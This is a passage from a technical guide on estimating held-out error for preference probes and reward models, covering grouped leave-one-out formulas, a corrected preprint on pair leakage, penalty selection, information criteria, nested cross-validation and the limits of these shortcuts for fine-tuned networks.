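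For 5,000 pairs, 4,096 features and groups of six, the blocks add about 10⁸ operations to the 2.4 × 10¹¹ needed for the factorisation and the leverages. The groups can differ in size and need not reflect any dependence between pairs. If they are random tenths of the data, the formula gives the exact result of ten-fold cross-validation from one fit. With only ten large groups, though, refitting ten times is simpler.

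The formula also works when a probe fitted to single items is used to compare two items. The developer can leave out both items as a group, which gives a prediction for each from the same refit, and check whether the two predictions are in the right order.

### The Newton version for logistic probes

For the Bradley–Terry loss, removing a group takes its slopes out of the gradient and its curvatures out of the Hessian A. Write ℓ′_B for the vector of slopes, S_B for the diagonal matrix of curvatures and M = Z_BA⁻¹Z_Bᵀ, where Z_B holds the group's difference vectors. One Newton step from the full fit is

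w₋B ≈ w + (A − Z_BᵀS_BZ_B)⁻¹Z_Bᵀℓ′_B.

The Woodbury identity, which extends Sherman–Morrison to changes of higher rank, turns this into

left-out margins ≈ m_B + M(I − S_BM)⁻¹ℓ′_B.

With one row, M is the number a from the single-row formula. With squared loss, the result is the exact block formula above.

The pair from the previous section has a training margin of 0.5, a slope of −0.378, a curvature of 0.235 and a = 1.5. If the developer stores every pair twice and doubles the penalty, the fit stays the same but a halves to 0.75. Leaving out one copy then gives a margin of 0.16, so the pair counts as correctly ranked. Leaving out both copies gives −0.37, the same as leaving out the pair when it is stored once.

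Removing a group moves the weights further than removing a single row, so the curvature of the remaining losses can change more and the Newton step is less accurate. Large groups, such as all the pairs one annotator labeled, need exact refits. The earlier check against 50 exact refits also works for small groups. The influence-function version, m_B + Mℓ′_B, also gets less accurate as group size increases, because it ignores the group's combined leverage, which is larger for larger groups.

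Some models include the group structure directly, for example by giving each annotator a personal weight vector w + uₐ and penalising the deviations uₐ with a second strength λᵤ. For squared loss, this is still ridge regression, with each inner product zᵢᵀzⱼ in G multiplied by 1 + λ/λᵤ when the same annotator judged both rows, so the block formula remains exact. Leaving out one row tests predictions for an annotator whose taste the model has already partly learned. Leaving out all of an annotator's rows sets uₐ to zero and tests predictions for a new annotator. These two errors can differ a great deal, so one can't be used in place of the other.

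### A published correction

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a preprint by Jan Kirin, documents how splitting by row can affect a preference probe. It studies Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, on conversations from HH-RLHF. Version 1 reported that a probe on difference vectors ranked 84.5% of pairs correctly, while a probe that labels single replies as preferred or rejected was right only 21.75% of the time, far below chance. Kirin took the gap as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply.

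Version 3, dated November 2026, withdraws that evidence. With each pair kept on one side of the split, and with a separate fault in the truncation of long texts corrected, the two figures are 61.5% and 54.9%. (The 61.9% quoted near the start is for another fine-tuned version of the same model.)

Both of the original probes were tested on rows whose partners were often in the training set, but one score came out too high and the other too low. The direction of the error depends on how similar the partners are. When a held-out row is closely related to one training row and has little in common with the rest, its prediction is roughly that training row's label times the inner product of the two feature vectors, divided by a positive number.

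- Mirrored rows have opposite labels and a negative inner product. The probe gives the held-out row the opposite of its partner's label, which is correct.
- The preferred and rejected replies to one prompt also have opposite labels, but their feature vectors both contain the whole conversation and are similar, so the inner product is positive. The probe gives the held-out reply its partner's label, which is wrong.

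In version 1, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. If the probe was no better than chance on the other 26%, it correctly labelled only about 12% of the replies whose partner was in the training set.

On the same held-out pairs, the two corrected probes have accuracies of 61.5% and 60.8%, a difference of 0.7 points with an interval from −0.2 to 1.7. A linear probe could not have answered the original question anyway, because scoring a difference vector is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting the scores.

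Some of the changes in accuracy between 84.5% and 61.5% had causes other than leakage. Version 2 split the data by pair and reported 56.5%, which was too low. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, and keeping only the first 384 tokens of long conversations removed that reply from many of them. This left 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs with identical inputs, and another 34 pairs had identical full texts. All 649 had a margin of exactly zero, and the evaluation counted them as errors. Counting ties as one half raises 56.5% to 60.6%, and keeping the end of each conversation also gives 60.6%. The 61.5% figure uses only the features from the last of the four passes. Kirin found no record of how version 1 truncated its texts, and version 1's 84.5% came from only 1,000 examples, so the exact share of the fall due to leakage is unknown.

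The study has one author and covers one model family and one dataset, and its numbers may not carry over to other probes. The algebra behind the leak applies to any dataset that stores each pair as two rows and splits the rows at random. One line of code can check for the leak by counting the pairs with rows on both sides of the split, which should be zero.

Mirrored copies are useful at test time for models that read both replies together. Version 1 included a nonlinear evaluator of this kind, tested with the preferred reply always first. Rerunning that test gives 94.9% accuracy, but putting the preferred reply second gives 19.2%, because in 75.8% of pairs the evaluator picks whichever reply comes first. Scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other removes this bias and gives 64.7%. A linear probe without an intercept, applied to difference vectors, does not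 need this check because reversing the order only changes the sign of its score.

### Utilities fitted from one set of choices

The task utilities in Gilg and colleagues' work are fitted jointly to pairwise choices. Splitting the tasks at random would not by itself make the test labels independent of the training labels, because a choice between a training task and a test task would affect both tasks' labels. Gilg and colleagues avoid this by measuring the test tasks in a separate run.

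An experiment on Gemma-3-27B shows how much the labels depend on the other tasks in the pool. Gilg and colleagues removed each of five source datasets in turn, dropped every choice that involved a removed task, and refitted both the utilities and the probe. The remaining tasks' new utilities correlated with their old ones at 0.931 to 0.990. The probe's direction changed more, with cosine similarities to the original between 0.705 and 0.959. Removing Alpaca, a set of instructions, produced the lowest similarity.

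Even with independent labels, the test tasks resemble the training tasks in subject, so the researchers also held out each of 14 topics in turn. The falls in correlation given earlier correspond to larger rises in the unexplained share of the variance (one minus the squared correlation), from 25% to 30% on Gemma and from 11% to 24% on Qwen-3.5-122B. A baseline probe on the embeddings of a separate text encoder lost more than the main probes, which suggests it relied more on topic.

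Neither the single-row identity nor the block formula can reproduce such a test when the utilities come from one joint fit, because removing a task changes the labels of all the others. A developer who has kept the individual choices can skip the utilities and fit a Bradley–Terry probe directly to the difference vectors. To test the probe on a choice between two unfamiliar tasks, the group left out must include every choice that involves either task. These groups overlap, but this is fine if each contributes only the margin of the choice being tested. With 1,000 tasks that each appear in ten choices, there are 5,000 rows and each group has 19 rows, which is small enough for the Newton version.

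### CorrGCV

Generalised cross-validation uses only the training error and the average leverage, so it cannot leave out a group. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) derive a replacement, CorrGCV, in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*. They assume Gaussian features, a linear relation and a known matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between rows i and j in every feature.

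Ordinary GCV fails on correlated rows for two reasons. They carry less information than the same number of independent rows, so the effective regularisation κ is larger than the average leverage h̄ implies. If the rows also share noise, each row helps the probe fit the noise in the rows correlated with it, which lowers the training error further. In simulations with strong correlations, two simpler corrections also failed, one by overestimating the error and the other by underestimating it.

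The corrected estimate is

error on new data ≈ (κ/μ) × h̄/(h̄ − t) × training error,

where μ = λ/n as before. If the developer knows the eigenvalues cₖ of C, the two unknowns take three steps:

1. Find the positive number κ̃ for which (1/n) Σ cₖ/(cₖ + κ̃) equals h̄.
2. Set κ/μ = 1/(κ̃h̄).
3. Set t = (1/n) Σ cₖ²/(cₖ + κ̃)².

For independent rows, every cₖ is 1. Then t = h̄², both factors equal 1/(1 − h̄), and the result is ordinary GCV.

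Suppose, for example, that each prompt has k ranked replies with independent features, and the dataset contains all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Two pairs that share a reply have a correlation of ½ or −½. For each prompt, C then has k − 1 eigenvalues equal to k/2, and the rest are zero. The three steps then give the training error divided by (1 − kh̄/2)². With four replies, the six pairs count as only three, so at an average leverage of 0.2 CorrGCV multiplies the training error by 2.78, whereas ordinary GCV multiplies it by 1.56. Mirrored pairs also have half their eigenvalues equal to 2 and half equal to 0, so CorrGCV on mirrored rows is the same as ordinary GCV on the original pairs.

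The correction requires the noise to have the same correlations as the features. This holds if each label is the difference of two ratings with independent errors, because pairs that share a reply then also share its rating error. It does not hold if the judge compared every pair afresh. Atanasov and colleagues show that when the correlations differ, the training error is no longer proportional to the error on new data, so no multiplier of this kind exists. Ordinary GCV still works in one such case, when the noise is correlated but the features of different rows are not. An annotator who grades every pair slightly high therefore does not affect GCV if that person's difference vectors are uncorrelated. This result does not cover an annotator who favours long replies, because the shared part of the label then depends on the features.

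The same theory gives the expected error when a test row is correlated with training rows. If a test pair shares one reply, and that reply's rating error, with a single training pair, and all other rows are unrelated, its expected squared error is lower than an unrelated pair's by a fraction (1 − (1 − h̄)²)/4. The reduction is 9% when the average leverage h̄ is 0.2, as for a strongly regularised probe, and 24% when it is 0.8, as for a flexible one.

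When pairs share prompts or annotators, C is usually unknown. The block formula requires only that the groups be independent of each other. It doesn't need C or matching noise, so it is the better choice for any probe small enough to factorise.

### Choosing the group

The right group depends on what will be new when the developer uses the model.

| Intended use | Rows to leave out together |
|---|---|
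| New replies to the same prompts, same annotators | All rows that contain either reply |
| New prompts, same annotators | All rows with the same prompt |
| New annotators | All rows by the same annotator |
| New subjects | All rows on the same topic |

Most reward models will score replies to new prompts, so grouping rows by prompt is a sensible default. Leaving out too little makes the estimate optimistic, while leaving out too much makes it pessimistic, partly because each refit has less data and partly because it is tested on a harder task than the model will face. If both the prompts and the annotators will be new, each row's group is all the rows that share its prompt or its annotator. These groups overlap, like those for tasks above. Merging them until none overlap would usually put the entire dataset into one group, because annotators connect the prompts. No grouping of the existing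 prompts can test the model on replies from another policy.

The same grouping should determine the standard error. If each prompt contributes six pairs whose losses have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average loss is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times what it would be for independent pairs, and the interval is about 1.6 times as wide. Resampling whole prompts instead of rows accounts for this correlation, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compute their intervals this way.

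Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also studied a use that no grouping of pairs can test: developers sometimes use a reward model to select the best replies from a pool that spans many prompts. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change which replies the model selects, but leaves every difference within that prompt unchanged. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on ratings from 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested them on 1,123 others. The version whose training ignored each prompt's average rating ranked 76.1% of pairs within prompts correctly, compared with 75.3% for the other version. But when each version kept the 30% of replies it scored highest, the ratings of the replies kept by the more accurate ranker averaged 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. To estimate error for this use, a developer needs ratings of single replies, with whole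 prompts held out of training.

### Items that appear in only one comparison

An item with a single comparison can cause trouble, depending on how the model scores it. In the original Bradley–Terry model, each item has its own free strength. Han, Xu and Chen (2020), in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks*, give a condition under which the fit without a penalty has a unique, finite solution. For every division of the items into two nonempty sets, some item in the first set must have beaten some item in the second. An item with one comparison violates this condition because it has either no win or no loss, and its fitted score diverges to plus or minus infinity. An item with one win and one loss can satisfy the condition in the full fit, but not after either comparison is left out.

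A penalty keeps the scores finite, but an item whose only comparison is removed gets a score of zero, so the prediction depends entirely on its opponent. Against an opponent with a score of −1, the model gives any such item a 73% chance of winning. When pairs are chosen at random, it takes a fair number of comparisons to avoid such cases. Han and colleagues note that if the average number of comparisons per item is below the natural logarithm of the number of items, the items probably fall into at least two sets with no comparison between them, and scores in different sets have no common scale. For 6,000 items, that threshold is about nine comparisons per item.

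A reward model or probe with shared features does not have this problem. It scores an unfamiliar item using weights learned from other items, so a reply that appears in only one comparison is a normal test case. If the other reply in that comparison, the prompt and the annotator also appear nowhere else, the group has one row and the single-row formula is correct.

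## Choosing the penalty, and the bias that choosing adds

With a leave-one-out error for every penalty, a developer can choose λ in four steps:

1. Lay out a grid of penalties, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. Compute the leave-one-out error at each penalty, leaving out whole groups where rows share a prompt or an annotator.
3. Pick the penalty with the lowest error.
4. If it lies at either end of the grid, extend the grid in that direction and look again.

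The error at the chosen penalty slightly underestimates the error on new pairs, because the search favours candidates that happened to do well on the pairs used to compare them. If the developer chooses only λ, this bias is usually a fraction of a percentage point. It can reach several points when the search also covers dozens of layers.

### The grid and its edges

A ridge penalty λ multiplies the fit along direction k by Λₖ/(Λₖ + λ), where Λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ. When λ is ten times the largest eigenvalue, every direction keeps less than a tenth of its unpenalised fit, so there is little reason to try larger values. For a logistic probe, the grid can stop at a quarter of that value, because no pair's curvature exceeds 0.25. Doubling all the features multiplies both the eigenvalues and the best λ by four, so a grid scaled to the largest eigenvalue suits every layer, while a fixed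 set of penalties may not. The 29-value grid in *World Properties without World Models* has four penalties per factor of ten, a spacing fine enough for most purposes.

For the three pairs worked by hand earlier, the best penalty for the probe without an intercept was the smallest in scikit-learn's default grid. Extending the grid to smaller penalties lowers the leave-one-out error from 0.837 to 0.823 at a penalty of 0.01. The error approaches 0.821 as the penalty goes to zero, so by this estimate the probe needs no penalty.

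As λ grows without limit, every prediction goes to zero and the leave-one-out error approaches the average of y². Stephenson, Frangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we globally optimize cross-validation loss?* that if the curve is still falling there, the data contain too little signal to beat a prediction of zero. A wider grid won't help in that case.

The same paper shows that the ridge leave-one-out curve can have more than one minimum. Stephenson and colleagues drew 400 random subsets of 50 rows from a dataset relating red wine quality to 11 chemical measurements. The curve had several minima in 12 of the subsets, and in the one they plotted, the minima differed substantially in both penalty and error. This can also happen with larger datasets. With 2,938 rows on life expectancy, the curve had one minimum when they used all 20 features, but often had more when they kept only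 the leading principal components.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that, for a large dataset, the cross-validation error has a single minimum as the penalty varies if the singular values of the feature matrix are nearly equal, the unpenalised fit is reasonably good and no row has too much leverage. Network features are unlikely to have nearly equal singular values, given the power-law spectra that Wei and colleagues measured. The proof also requires more rows than features. In preliminary experiments, Stephenson and colleagues found the same behaviour in penalised logistic regression.

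A developer should therefore compute the whole curve instead of stopping at the first penalty where the error rises or following the gradient from a single starting point. For ridge, this takes little extra computation after one eigendecomposition.

### Squared error, log loss and accuracy

The best λ can depend on the measure of error. Suppose a logistic probe has one feature, and the two options differ on it by 1 in half of the pairs and by 3 in the other half. The judge prefers the option with more of the feature 60% of the time when the difference is 1, and 90% of the time when it is 3. The penalty can only scale the single weight w.

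Accuracy is 75% for every positive w, so it can't be used to choose λ. Log loss is lowest at w = 0.66. Squared error, with a target margin of 1, is lowest at w = 0.26 because it penalizes margins above 1. When the difference is 3, the favourite's true chance is 90%, and the probe predicts 88% at w = 0.66 but only 69% at w = 0.26.

With many features, λ also changes the direction of w, so accuracy does vary with the penalty. But accuracy moves in steps of 1/n and ignores how narrowly the probe got each pair right, so the penalty that maximises it is erratic. Log loss is the better criterion for a Bradley–Terry probe. If only the ranking matters, the developer can first multiply the left-out margins at each penalty by the single factor that minimises their log loss, so that the scale of the margins doesn't affect the comparison.

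### Flat curves and the one-standard-error rule

Often many penalties do about equally well. In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, Cao and Stringer (2026) fitted a penalised regression to 100 simulated observations. The error on new data rose when the penalty λ was too large but was almost the same at all the smaller penalties. When many penalties give such similar errors, it is hard to tell from the data which is best, but choosing the wrong one among them adds little error.

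The one-standard-error rule breaks such ties by choosing the largest penalty whose estimated error is within one standard error of the minimum. A pairwise accuracy of 65% estimated from 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the rule can lower the estimated accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

That standard error is the wrong one for comparing penalties, because both probes are scored on the same pairs and most of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Suppose exactly one probe is right on 40 of the 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √40/1,000, or 0.6 points. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is easier than estimating the error of either. Fox and Monette use the same folds for all competing models in their R package for this reason.

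The rule is appealing because it can produce a simpler model. A larger λ may remove hundreds of features under a lasso penalty, but it removes none under a squared-norm penalty, so the minimum is the better default for ridge and logistic probes.

### Takeuchi's and Akaike's information criteria

Information criteria add a correction to the training loss instead of leaving anything out. Takeuchi's criterion follows from the leave-one-out formula for logistic probes by two approximations:

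1. Use the influence-function version of the left-out margin, m + ℓ′a, where a = zᵀA⁻¹z and A is the Hessian.
2. Replace the loss curve by its tangent at m, so that the left-out loss becomes ℓ(m) + (ℓ′)²a.

Summing over pairs gives

leave-one-out loss ≈ Σ ℓ(mᵢ) + Σ (ℓ′ᵢ)²aᵢ.

With λ = 0, twice this sum is Takeuchi's information criterion. Akaike's is the special case in which the model is correct. Suppose that for some pair the model gives option A a probability of q, and that judges really do choose A with that probability. The squared slope is (1 − q)² when A wins and q² when it loses, so its average is

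q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q),

which is the curvature ℓ″. The correction then becomes Σ ℓ″ᵢaᵢ, the effective degrees of freedom, which without a penalty is simply the number of features d. So Akaike's criterion adds d to the summed log loss and doubles the result.

Takeuchi's correction can be much larger than Akaike's when a probe is overconfident. For example, if every margin is 3 or −3 and the probe ranks 65% of pairs correctly, the average squared slope is 0.319 and the curvature is 0.045. If a is also the same for every pair, Takeuchi's correction is seven times as large as Akaike's.

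Both approximations behind Takeuchi's criterion lower the estimate. For the pair with a training margin of 0.5 and a = 1.5, the left-out loss is 0.90 by the Newton step, 0.73 by the influence version, and 0.69 by Takeuchi's formula. The Newton step uses the same quantities as Takeuchi's correction, so a developer who can compute the correction has no reason to prefer it to the Newton step.

Akaike's criterion is even simpler. The lecture notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* explain that it is equivalent to Mallows's Cp in linear regression with Gaussian noise. But it works only when there are few features. With 2,000 pairs and 4,096 features, an unpenalised probe can reach a training loss of zero, and the criterion then gives 2.05 per pair (before doubling) whatever the labels are, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

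The Bayesian information criterion penalizes each feature by half the logarithm of n, or 4.3 at n = 5,000, while Akaike's penalty is 1 per feature. The Bayesian criterion is designed to find the true model among the candidates as n grows, and Akaike's is designed to give low prediction error when none of the candidates is exactly true. According to the same notes, no criterion can have both advantages in full. Both normally use the number of parameters, d, which is the same at every λ, so a developer can use them to choose a ridge penalty only by replacing d with the effective degrees of freedom.

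### The marginal likelihood

In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior that gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the recorded choices averaged over weights drawn from this prior. It usually peaks at an intermediate λ. When λ is very large, all the weights are tiny and each option in a pair gets a probability near 1/2. When λ is very small, most draws have such large weights that they give many of the recorded choices a probability near zero.

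No closed formula for this average exists with the logistic loss. The Laplace approximation replaces the logarithm of the integrand by a quadratic around the fitted w, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one. In the notation used here, the formula that Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give becomes

log evidence ≈ −Σ ℓ(mᵢ) − (λ/2)‖w‖² + (d/2) log λ − ½ log det A.

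The first two terms sum to the negative of the objective that the fit minimises. The last two sum to −½ Σ log(1 + ρₖ/λ), where the ρₖ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian without its penalty. They lower the evidence for every direction in which the data narrow down the weights. The factorisation used for leave-one-out also gives the determinant, so computing the evidence takes almost no extra work.

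Treating the ρₖ as fixed and setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = df/‖w‖²,

where df is the effective degrees of freedom. A developer can therefore set λ without a grid by fitting the probe, updating λ with this formula and repeating until it settles. For the three hand-worked pairs with a noise variance of 1, the squared-error version settles at λ = 1.51. Leave-one-out favoured no penalty, and it puts the error at λ = 1.51 at 1.07 instead of 0.82. Three pairs can't show which is right, but the two criteria clearly need not agree.

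Lotfi and colleagues argue that they answer different questions. The log evidence is a sum of one-step predictions:

log evidence = log P(pair 1) + log P(pair 2 given pair 1) + … + log P(pair n given all the others).

The first term is log ½ at every λ, because a prior centred on zero gives both responses in the first pair an equal chance of being preferred. The next terms test a model trained on only one, two or three pairs, and they count as much as the last term, which tests a model trained on n − 1 pairs. Only the last term is relevant to held-out error. If the developer averages predictions over the posterior, the distribution of weights given the data, the average of the last term over all orderings is exactly minus the leave-one-out log loss.

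In one example from Lotfi and colleagues, 100 noisy points came from a curve with nine frequencies. A nine-frequency model predicted new points better than a three-frequency model when trained on more than 50 points. But the log evidence was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger, and it remained higher for the smaller model until there were 297 points. When Lotfi and colleagues dropped the early terms of the log evidence and conditioned on 85 points, the larger model scored 28.9 and the smaller 11.45.

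They also ranked 25 image classifiers by their Laplace evidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ranking correlated positively with test accuracy at a prior precision (their λ) of 100, but negatively at 0.1 and more negatively at 0.001, although the penalty had little effect on accuracy. Dropping the early terms made the correlation positive at both high and low penalties, but the largest convolutional networks remained outliers. These networks were accurate but overconfident, and rescaling their outputs improved the agreement.

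Part of that failure arises because a deep network's posterior has many peaks and the Laplace approximation describes only one. A linear probe's posterior has a single peak, so the approximation is much better there, but the mismatch between the two questions remains. In Cao and Stringer's simulation, restricted maximum likelihood, which is closely related to the evidence, favored some small penalties over others much more strongly than their nearly equal errors justified.

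Choosing penalties by maximizing the evidence is more attractive when there are many of them, such as one per layer in a probe that uses all 60 layers of a model. A grid search over 60 penalties is impractical, but a gradient method can adjust them all at once to increase the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues warn that tuning enough hyperparameters this way can overfit the evidence itself.

The same Gaussian approximation also gives the uncertainty in a reward head's scores. The posterior variance of the margin on a new pair is zᵀA⁻¹z, the same expression as a in the leave-one-out formula. Averaging the predicted probability over this uncertainty approximately divides the margin by √(1 + πa/8). For a pair with a margin of 0.5 and a = 1.5, the probability falls from 62% to 60%. The adjustment moves the probability toward 50% but doesn't change which reply scores higher.

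### How far the best of many candidates is inflated

Suppose a developer fits a probe to each of 60 layers and estimates each probe's accuracy from the same 1,000 pairs. If every probe would rank 65% of new pairs correctly, each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. The largest of 60 independent Gaussian errors is on average 2.32 standard errors above zero, so the best layer would appear to reach about 68.5%, which is 3.5 points too high.

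Errors at different layers are correlated, because a pair that is hard at one layer is usually hard at the next. The developer can measure this by counting the pairs that only one of two layers ranks correctly. If these pairs are a share q of the total and both layers are 65% accurate, the correlation between their errors is 1 − q/0.455. The inflation is then the value for independent errors multiplied by the square root of one minus the correlation.

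| Pairs that only one of two layers ranks correctly | Correlation | Inflation of the best of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45.5% | 0 | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 0.89 | 1.2 points |

Neighbouring penalties give far more similar results than different layers do. With 20 penalties and a correlation of 0.99, the inflation is about 0.3 points. It is also smaller when the candidates differ in quality, because fewer of them could come first. Adding candidates raises it only slowly, from 3.5 points with 60 independent configurations to 4.6 with 540, the number searched in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.

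Selecting features adds more bias than choosing the penalty, because there are so many possible subsets. The lecture notes give an example with 100 rows, 500 features of pure noise and labels with a variance of 1. Stepwise selection picked 25 features using all the rows. The exact leave-one-out formula, applied to the final model, then gave a squared error of 0.217, although no model can do better than 1. The formula is correct for a model whose 25 features were fixed in advance, but here they had been chosen using every label, including the one left out each time.

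### Putting the search inside the folds

The remedy is to leave pairs out of the search as well as the fit:

1. Divide the data into ten outer folds, keeping related rows together.
2. Leave out one fold and run the entire search on the rest, with its own leave-one-out errors for every layer and penalty.
3. Score the winner on the fold left out.
4. Repeat for the other folds and average the scores.

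The developer then runs the search again on all the data and uses the winner. Different folds may choose different layers, which is fine because the average error describes the whole procedure. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008) calls this kind of error rate "external", meaning that gene selection is repeated in every training subset, and uses "internal" for an error rate where selection happens only once. Fox and Monette's package can cross-validate a whole selection procedure this way, including one that itself uses cross-validation.

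This outer loop is usually called nested cross-validation. The earlier estimate for the approximate leave-one-out calculation was two to three seconds per penalty, with 5,000 pairs and 4,096 features. At that rate, a logistic search over 60 layers and 20 penalties takes about 50 minutes, excluding the fits, and repeating it in ten outer folds takes about eight hours. Ridge is much faster because each layer needs only one factorisation per fold.

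*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) describes a correction that needs no further fits. For each fold, the developer takes the overall winner's error on that fold and subtracts the lowest error any candidate reached there. The average of these differences estimates the bias, and the developer adds it to the winner's cross-validation error.

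For example, suppose layer A has error rates of 30%, 36% and 33% on three folds, and layer B has 34%, 32% and 36%. We choose layer A because its average error is lower, at 33% compared with 34%. Layer A's error exceeds the lower of the two errors on each fold by 0, 4 and 0 points. Adding the average of these differences, 1.3 points, gives a corrected error of 34.3%.

The correction can overshoot, because a fold contains fewer pairs than the whole dataset and its minimum error is more extreme. If 60 layers are equally good and have independent errors, the lowest error in each of ten 100-pair folds is about 11 points below the true error. The winning layer's average error across folds is 3.5 points too low, so the correction is 7.6 points when it should be 3.5. With four folds, it would be about right. The correction does not work with leave-one-out, because each fold is a single pair and at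 least one layer will usually rank that pair correctly. The outer loop is more reliable if the developer has enough compute to run it.

### Intervals around a cross-validation estimate

The usual standard error is too small even when λ is fixed in advance, as the simulation near the start showed. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance.

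There is a second gap when a developer quotes the interval for one particular model. For ordinary least squares with Gaussian noise, Bates and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the estimate is larger in this case, by the variance of the model's error when labels are redrawn for the same features.

Their solution also has the name "nested cross-validation", but it produces an interval at a fixed λ and does nothing about selection bias. The steps are:

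1. Leave out one of K folds and cross-validate within the remaining K − 1, which gives an estimate of the error.
2. Fit the model to those K − 1 folds and measure its actual error on the fold left out.
3. Square the difference between the two, and subtract the part due to noise in the measured error, which is the variance of the losses on that fold divided by their number.
4. Average over the folds and over many random divisions of the data. The square root takes the place of the standard error.

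With five folds and the 200 random divisions that Bates and colleagues recommend, this takes 3,000 fits. Cao and Stringer obtain the same interval for ridge from one fit, using the block formula to leave out one or two folds at a time. When the number of folds grows with n, the formula reduces the work by a factor of order n, but with a few large folds the work can be of the same order as refitting. Cao and Stringer give a rule for telling which is faster. For 5,000 pairs in five folds, the blocks have up to 2,000 rows, and the 200 divisions take about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or three minutes per penalty at the speed assumed earlier.

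Intervals that achieve their stated coverage are often wide. Even the ordinary 95% interval that Fox and Monette report for the earlier regression on 392 cars runs from 15.9 to 22.9, around a ten-fold cross-validation estimate of 19.4. Their package omits intervals by default when there are fewer than 400 cases.

### When a small test set is still worth its cost

An outer loop can repeat only the decisions that a program makes. If the developer looked at early results and rewrote the labelling instructions, dropped odd prompts or tried another base model, the loop cannot rerun those choices inside each fold. A set of pairs that nobody has looked at gives an unbiased estimate however messy the search was, provided the developer uses it once. Using it to choose among ten finalists brings back selection bias of up to about 1.5 standard errors.

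The size of the dataset matters too. With 300 pairs, a test set of 100 would give a 95% interval of about plus or minus nine points and take away a third of the probe's training data, so the outer loop is better. With 5,000 pairs, a test set of 500 gives an interval of about plus or minus four points. If the probe's error falls with more data as slowly as error did on the CIFAR-100 features that Wei and colleagues studied, training on 4,500 pairs instead of 5,000 raises the probe's error by little more than 1%.

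Holding test pairs out of the search is more precaution than choosing λ alone requires. It is worthwhile when the search covered many layers and the accuracy estimate will be used to decide whether to train a policy against the reward model, since overestimating accuracy by two or three points could change that decision. The test pairs should come from prompts and annotators that appear nowhere in the search.

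## Why the shortcuts fail for fully fine-tuned reward models

Applying the leave-one-out formula to the last hidden layer of a fine-tuned reward model gives an estimate close to the training error. The model usually ends in a linear head, so the formula can be computed from that layer's difference vectors, but it treats the features as fixed. Fine-tuning has already shaped those features using every pair, including the one left out.

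Suppose a network has memorised a pair. The pair has a margin of 4, and its value of a in the last layer is 1.5. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.982, so the slope is −0.018 and the leverage is 0.026. The Newton formula gives a left-out margin of

4 − 0.018 × 1.5/(1 − 0.026) = 3.97.

The log loss rises only from 0.018 to 0.019. If the developer had trained the whole network without this pair, its margin might have been −1 and its loss 1.31, 70 times as high. The formula doesn't include this effect because it refits only the head and keeps the features, which were trained partly on this pair.

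The leave-one-out estimate can be badly wrong when the labels are random. *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) recounts a 2017 finding by Zhang and co-workers that networks can fit entirely random labels almost perfectly. Suppose a network does this by moving the difference vectors of all 5,000 training pairs to nearly the same vector. Removing one pair then barely changes the head, so the leave-one-out accuracy is 100%, while the accuracy on new pairs is 50%.

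The leave-one-out formula is valid when the features were learned from other data, as with a frozen base model. A developer can also fine-tune on half of the prompts, freeze the network, and fit a new head to the other half. Leave-one-out on the second half is then valid for the new head, although each stage has only half the labels.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume fixed features, a unique minimum, training to convergence, an invertible Hessian, and a small change when one example is removed. A linear probe with a reasonable penalty and a good optimiser meets these conditions well enough, but training a whole network usually violates most of them.

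In a deep network, the gradient of a pair's margin with respect to all the weights replaces the difference vector z. This gradient changes throughout training, so the features are not fixed even when no pair is removed.

The minimum is not unique either. A network with more weights than training examples has many weight settings with equally low loss, and the starting weights help determine which one training reaches. A linear probe without a penalty behaves the same way. For example, with two pairs z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), both labelled 1, gradient descent on squared error from w = (0, 0) converges to w = (1, 1). Removing the second pair and retraining from (0, 0) gives (1, 0), so the left-out pair has a margin of 0. Retraining from (1, 1) instead leaves the weights unchanged, because the remaining pair already has zero loss, so the left-out pair keeps its margin of 1.

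Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a pair by extrapolating from a tiny reduction in its weight in the objective. In the same example, giving the second pair half its normal weight, or a hundredth, still leads to (1, 1) if gradient descent runs for long enough. The margin drops from 1 to 0 only when the weight reaches zero, so no derivative at full weight can predict the drop. Similarly, a network that memorises a pair at full weight would probably also memorise it at 90% weight.

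Training also rarely converges. The Newton derivation requires a zero gradient, but reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, which may end far from that point. Stopping early makes the formulas wrong even for a linear probe, as the results on generalised cross-validation showed.

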